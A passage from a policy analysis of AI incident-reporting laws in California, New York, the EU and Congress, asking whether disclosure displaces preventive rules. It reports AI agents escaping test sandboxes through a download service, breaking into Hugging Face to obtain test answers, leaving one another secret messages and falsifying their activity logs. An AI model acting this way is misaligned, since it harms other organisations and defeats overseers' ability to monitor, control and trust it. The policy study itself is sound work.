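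New York's legislature passed an earlier version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The escape from a test into another company's server would very likely have qualified. The amended act closely follows California's approach, so it probably requires no report. In Illinois, too, whether a report is due depends on whether loss of control counts without an injury.

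The answer is less clear in the EU. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" harms such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. None of these happened here, but a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights also counts, so the developer might have to report if the files contained personal data. A provider that has signed the code of practice would probably have to report anyway, because the code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and a model's theft of its own weights.

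The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours, since it covers "Loss of control of such model" with no condition about injury. The bill does not define loss of control, but the more natural reading is that a model acting on another company's server without permission is out of its developer's control, however briefly. The developer could still argue that it kept control because its engineers shut the model down within two hours, and the bill does not clearly let the Under Secretary settle the point by regulation.

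The Secretary could not suspend the model merely because it escaped, since an emergency order requires a present or impending risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage. If the developer is in the very large group, the Under Secretary could order a new outside assessment after the incident. The reporting section would not require the developer to tell the company whose server the model entered. Breach notification laws might require that company to notify its own customers, but it would first have to discover the intrusion.

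### What officials will publish about the reports

California's Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature its first summary of incidents by 1 January 2027. No official count existed by early December 2026, and state law exempts the reports from public records requests. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as written, the first federal summary would be due by 1 January 2028.

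Both summaries would give anonymous totals and leave out details that could endanger trade secrets or security. Very few companies train models above the threshold, so officials may say little because even an anonymous description might identify one of them. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that no model had escaped its developer's control or that several had escaped without injuring anyone.

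California's attorney general must publish a summary of whistleblowers' reports by the same date, which may offer a partial check on companies' incident reporting. If employees report serious dangers in a year when their companies report no incidents, officials would have a reason to ask whether the companies are hiding incidents or the definition of an incident is too narrow. The June draft of the federal bill included whistleblower protection, but the summary from Trahan's office lists none in the FRONTIER Act.

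### Three disclosure fallacies

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (January 2026), Shen, Liu and colleagues criticised laws that make developers describe the data they use to train AI models, such as the California law that xAI challenged. They identify three fallacies in these policies, each a gap between what lawmakers want and what disclosure achieves. They did not study incident reporting, but much of their argument applies to it.

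The "specification gap" is the difference between a law's goal and the information it requires. For example, people cannot learn from a general description of the training data whether a developer used their personal information. To find out, they would need some access to the data, such as a tool that checks whether a particular document is in it.

This criticism fits SB 53 well. The Assembly committee said the bill's incident reports were meant to ensure that "severe or high-risk events are tracked", but the final definition leaves out most high-risk events that injure no one. The FRONTIER Act would close much of this gap by counting loss of control and stolen weights even when no one is injured. Neither requires a count of the times a model tried to escape and failed, although that count could show whether the danger is growing, as near-miss records did at Reagan National Airport.

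The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires and what anyone can check. Shen and colleagues explain that outsiders can sometimes test whether a developer used the data it lists, but have almost no way to tell whether the list is complete. Incident reports have the same weakness, because officials can investigate a reported escape but have nothing on file about an unreported one.

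This is more serious when the incident happens inside the developer's own network. Another company may notice and complain if a model enters its server, but if a model disables monitoring inside the developer's network, only the developer's staff can know. Even they may miss it, and the reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. A developer that monitors its models poorly will therefore have fewer incidents to report.

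SB 53 relies on employees to reveal such omissions, and on the part of each developer's framework that describes how it identifies incidents. The FRONTIER Act would add a better check, verifiers with access to unredacted records, but only very large developers would have to hire a verifier. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold would have the same duty to report, but nobody would regularly check for omissions.

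The impact gap is the gap between publishing information and changing what developers do or what the public understands. Shen and colleagues, drawing on Ben-Shahar and Schneider, doubt that publishing information improves public understanding. That doubt hardly applies to incident reports, because they go to officials in confidence. Officials should be able to understand the reports if the agency hires people with the expertise.

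A more serious concern is whether reports change what developers do. The AI Office can require a provider to fix the cause of an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report but has no authority over the developer's next model. A report there will change how a company works only if the company acts voluntarily, the attorney general finds a breach of the law, or legislators use what they learn to write a stricter law.

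## Whether incident reporting is displacing preventive rules for frontier AI

California is the closest thing to a test of whether disclosure displaces preventive rules for AI. Its legislature passed a preventive safety bill in 2024, the governor vetoed it, and the senator who wrote it then wrote the disclosure law now in force. In late 2026 state officials began to move back towards preventive rules. This record does not fully support the claim that disclosure displaced preventive rules, because the veto came before the disclosure law. It also does not fully support the claim that disclosure led back to them, because no mandatory incident report prompted the change of course.

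### From a safety bill to a disclosure law

Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have regulated developers' conduct as well as their disclosures. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had to write safety protocols before training a model and be able to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess its risks and take reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee developers.

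OpenAI and other large technology companies fought the bill. Eight California members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it and called the risks "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but said he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. He also argued that a bill aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Critics of disclosure similarly complain that a visible measure persuades people the problem has been solved. Newsom made this complaint about a preventive bill, and a year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law that also covers only the largest models.

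The veto does not fit the strict definition of displacement. Newsom rejected a preventive bill, but no disclosure law for frontier AI existed at the time, and his stated reasons did not depend on one. A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Once Wiener knew that the governor would not sign a preventive bill, he could get only a disclosure bill, and SB 53 may then have made a second attempt at SB 1047 seem less urgent. Pressure for stronger rules continued, however. In January 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create an AI safety commission with power to regulate frontier companies.

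Between the two bills, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), first outlined the "trust but verify" approach to frontier AI, in which the state would trust companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies would verify what the companies said. The Assembly committee added yearly outside audits to SB 53 to follow the experts' advice on independent assessment, but legislators later removed them, so the final law relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say.

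Legislators also made three less conspicuous changes to the July 2025 draft. They removed damage to "rights in money or property" from the definition of a loss-of-control incident. They counted a model's deception of its developer only if it showed a greater risk of catastrophe. They also had developers report to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general, who enforces the act. A year later, whether the state would hear about the most serious AI incident yet depended on the narrower definition.

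### How the 2026 incidents became public

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in an isolated computing environment. The only way out was a connection to a service for downloading approved software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke into its systems to get them.

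Hugging Face itself detected the attack and reported it to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. It announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said the models were its own (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Other incidents came to light in similar ways.

| Incident | Who made it public |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos model, challenged to break out of an isolated system, went further than asked and reached the wider internet | Anthropic, in April |
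| OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July |
| An unreleased OpenAI model left its sandbox and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI, on 20 July |
| Models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems | The companies, after OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters |

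None of these incidents became public through a statutory report. An official at the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for one. The public has no right to see the reports, so a company could have filed one about some other event, but nobody has identified one.

It is not certain that the official was right. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain that only the law's deception category could have applied, because the hack injured nobody. Writing in July, they thought the hack arguably met the conditions on the deception itself, but that the hardest condition to show would be a materially greater catastrophic risk, which the law also requires.

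An investigation published in late August by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, strengthened the case for deception. It found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Falsified logs look like deception on any ordinary reading, although the condition about catastrophic risk remains open to dispute. The state official had spoken before these findings came out. Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a company cannot know whether an incident meets such conditions until somebody has investigated it, and reports are supposed to start those investigations.

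The investigators depended on OpenAI for access. The company limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An agency with investigative powers could have refused these terms.

Voluntary disclosure also gives a misleading picture of which companies are dangerous. Suppose five developers each have four escapes a year, and two of them publish half of theirs while the other three publish nothing. The public will hear of only four of the twenty escapes, all from the two most open companies, which will look more dangerous than the rest even though their records are no worse. Those two then have a reason to publish less next year. Requiring every developer to report all escapes would remove this disadvantage.

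California's officials had no records of the AI incidents and acted because newspapers reported them. The FAA, by contrast, did not act on the thousands of near-miss records it held before the Potomac collision.

### The state changes course

Some companies soon asked for stronger rules. On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it. OpenAI's proposal covered only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, so an escape that stayed inside the developer's own network would probably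 still go unreported.

In September Newsom signed one law under which the state will certify independent verification organisations and another that sets standards for AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to hire one. On 18 September, in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he told state agencies to advise him within two months on four further changes:

- placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of large developers
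- having them check the documents that developers must file
- requiring a "kill switch" whose effectiveness they would test
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover the recent losses of control

The kill switch had been in the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

The agencies' recommendations, published on 18 November, would bring back much of SB 1047 and go beyond it in places. The governor's office summarised them in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

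| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety rules | The developer, under a legal duty to take reasonable safeguards | The developer | The state sets a minimum for all companies |
| Outside checks | Audits | None | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down | No duty | The developer needs a verified shutdown plan, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
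| AI that designs its own successors | No specific limit | No specific limit | The state can cap its development and use |

None of this was law by early December. Newsom had raised the possibility of a special legislative session, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work on legislation from January. *What they are saying* (2026), a set of reactions that the governor's office chose to publish, is full of praise. But in it, Charlie Bullock of LawAI notes that the recommendations leave the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. The verifiers' independence may depend on that choice.

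If legislators adopt the recommendations, the sequence will end in stricter regulation, though not by the route that supporters of incident reporting have in mind. In his order, Newsom justified the changes by citing "revelations" about agents that hacked other companies and people who apparently tried to use AI to create bioweapons. The hacking revelations came from companies, the victim and the press.

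SB 53 did give the August hearing a legal threshold to measure the hack against, and that threshold's obvious failure gave legislators a specific amendment to make. The law also requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, which the governor's office presented in 2025 as a way to keep the law current, but Newsom did not wait for the annual review.

### Washington and the power to pre-empt

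The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress in July, would bar states from adding new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for frontier AI. If it passed, California probably could not widen its definition of an incident or require outside verification of companies' documents. Whether the state could still set safety standards or order a shutdown would depend on how courts read the text.

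Federal rules have advantages over state rules. Developers sell the same model in every state, so several different definitions of an incident would add cost without adding much knowledge. Arnold and Llerena, who want much stronger reporting, accept that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security threats. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing SB 1047 because, in his view, regulation belongs at the federal level.

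The argument's weakness is that Congress had passed nothing by early December. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race while they fight "commonsense guardrails". He pointed out that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws.

OpenAI prefers what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible laws that later become the national standard. This could work, but it would also spread any mistakes in the state laws. Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so the gap that left out the Hugging Face hack exists in all three states. If Congress copied the definition and barred states from changing it, the result would be a weak federal duty that states could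 not strengthen, as happened with cigarette labels.

Other federal proposals would not have this effect. The SAFE AI Act would let states go further than Congress, and the duty of care and blocking power under discussion in the Senate would be preventive. If Congress combined those measures with pre-emption, federal preventive rules would replace state ones, so the states' loss of authority would not be a shift towards disclosure. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, also wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development, and expects it in early 2027 at the soonest. However, a bargain before a vote could keep pre-emption and drop the preventive measures, since companies have the strongest reason to defend pre-emption.

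### Europe delays a different set of rules

The European Union has postponed some of the preventive rules in its AI Act. These rules require makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. They were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

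Europe's duties for general-purpose models, including the duty to mitigate systemic risks, went ahead on time, so frontier models there are subject to both a preventive duty and a reporting duty. The high-risk rules were delayed because standards are difficult to write, a problem that also slowed OSHA and NHTSA, and not because incident reporting displaced them.

### How much evidence to wait for

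The disagreement over timing starts from what policy writers call the evidence dilemma. Officials who act early, with little evidence, may adopt measures that are useless or unnecessary. If they wait, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk at all.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the best case for gathering evidence first. AI changes so quickly that a premature rule may lock in an ineffective policy, and companies hold much of the expertise needed to write a better one, so a law that makes them produce evidence improves every later decision. Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not all disinterested. The contributors say that SB 53 should not be "the final chapter" and that the government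 needs enough information on serious incidents.

Events in California partly support them. New evidence changed the governor's mind about a kill switch, and the proposed limits on AI that designs its successors address a danger that SB 1047 had no specific rule for. But the evidence did not come from the law designed to collect it. Officials had also never said which finding would lead them to a stricter rule, so they made the decision only after an event dramatic enough to dominate the news. The recommendations came almost 26 months after the veto. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by roughly two years.

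Supporters of binding standards reply that some precautions need no further study. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, compares the issue with national security, where governments plan before an attack. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit security in nuclear plants, says that such plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through its link to a download service. A rule requiring hacking tests to run on physically isolated machines would have closed that route, and an inspector could easily check compliance.

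It is harder to show that SB 1047 would have prevented the hack. The developer would still have written its own protocol, and OpenAI believed its environment was "highly isolated". A shutdown switch does nothing until somebody notices the escape, and the attack went on over a weekend. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company does not monitor models under evaluation by default. An auditor might have objected to that, so the audits are the part of SB 1047 most likely to have mattered. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the incident, but that does not mean it would have prevented it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, warns that even best practice may not contain more capable models, in which case a containment standard would be necessary but not enough.

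There is also a serious case for disclosure alone. It costs little, and published information changed what companies did in 2026. After the incidents, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, though no law required it to. Outside experts examined the public accounts within days and asked the questions that OpenAI had left unanswered. Arnold and Llerena would build on this with wider reporting, investigative powers and an agency able to revise the definition as it learns.

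The pause is weak evidence for a general policy. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web said that only the leading companies are in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily. Without common rules, disclosure puts the most pressure on companies that already care about their reputation for safety.

The choice also depends on what governments can administer. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues, examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It finds that proposals often do not match the harm they are meant to address, and that all four kinds of regulation raise the same practical questions. Government must coordinate and enforce the rules, their scope must not keep growing, and there must be an agreed measure of whether a system is trustworthy.

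The lack of an agreed measure of safety hurts licensing most, because an official cannot approve a model as safe without a test of safety. It also weakens auditing, since an auditor with no outside standard can only compare a company's conduct with its own promises. Registration is easier, but a register of developers reveals little about their models. Disclosure needs no safety test, but it does need a good definition of what to disclose. SB 53's definition was too narrow, and a wider one would have been easy to write because the July 2025 draft already contained one. The difficulty of measuring safety is therefore a good reason to hesitate over licensing, but it cannot explain why California failed to require a report on a model that had broken into another company.

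### Where displacement is likely

The conditions that distinguished trans fat from cigarettes give different answers for each regime.

| Regime | Power of the office that receives reports | Near misses | Room for stricter rules | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Cannot order a developer to change a model | Almost none | The legislature can add rules, and officials must recommend updates every year | Unlikely while the state remains free to act |
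| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Can order new assessments of the largest developers, while the Secretary can suspend a model in an emergency | Escapes and stolen weights, even without harm | New state duties on transparency, audits and reports barred | Likely for state rules, less likely for federal ones |
| SAFE AI Act, as outlined | Emergency power to stop dangerous models | Not defined | States can go further | Unlikely |
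| EU AI Act | Can require safeguards or withdraw a model | Some, under the voluntary code | Preventive duties already apply | Unlikely |

Officials have moved furthest towards new preventive rules in California, even though the state does badly on two conditions, the power of the receiving office and the coverage of near misses. The state had room to act, and the public learned of the incidents anyway. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion and OpenAI had kept quiet, the law would have produced no report and probably no executive order. The favourable result is therefore weak evidence that the law is well designed, because it depended on the victim noticing the intrusion.

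New York and Illinois share California's definition, but their histories suggest different conclusions. Bores says lobbying by OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Bloomberg led to the removal of wording in the RAISE Act that would have required a report on the hack. In Illinois, disclosure did not stop legislators from asking for more, and they added outside audits to their bill after California had dropped them.

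Enforcement could still give SB 53 some preventive effect, because developers must comply with their own frameworks. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denies the accusation, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The attorney general has since announced an investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

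### Why one state cannot settle the cause

To show that SB 53 displaced a preventive rule, a researcher would have to know what California would have done without it. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier and might well have vetoed a similar bill in 2025, in which case the alternative to SB 53 would have been no law. Showing that SB 53 led to the November recommendations would likewise require knowing how the state would have reacted to the same incidents without a disclosure law. Officials might have reacted just as strongly, because the news would have been the same.

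SB 53 can't be clearly credited with moving California, because any of several other changes at the time could have done so without it. Models became far more capable between 2024 and 2026. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown, and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and outside monitoring. Newsom was also near the end of his term and a likely presidential candidate, which gave him reason to contrast himself with the Trump administration.

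A comparison between states would be more informative. If states that never passed a disclosure law respond to the summer's incidents with safety standards as quickly as California does, SB 53 probably made little difference. California's 2027 legislative record will also help. The Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the governor and legislature, so committee analyses of the new bills could cite them. If the analyses cite only press coverage and company statements, mandatory reporting will have contributed little beyond showing that it failed.
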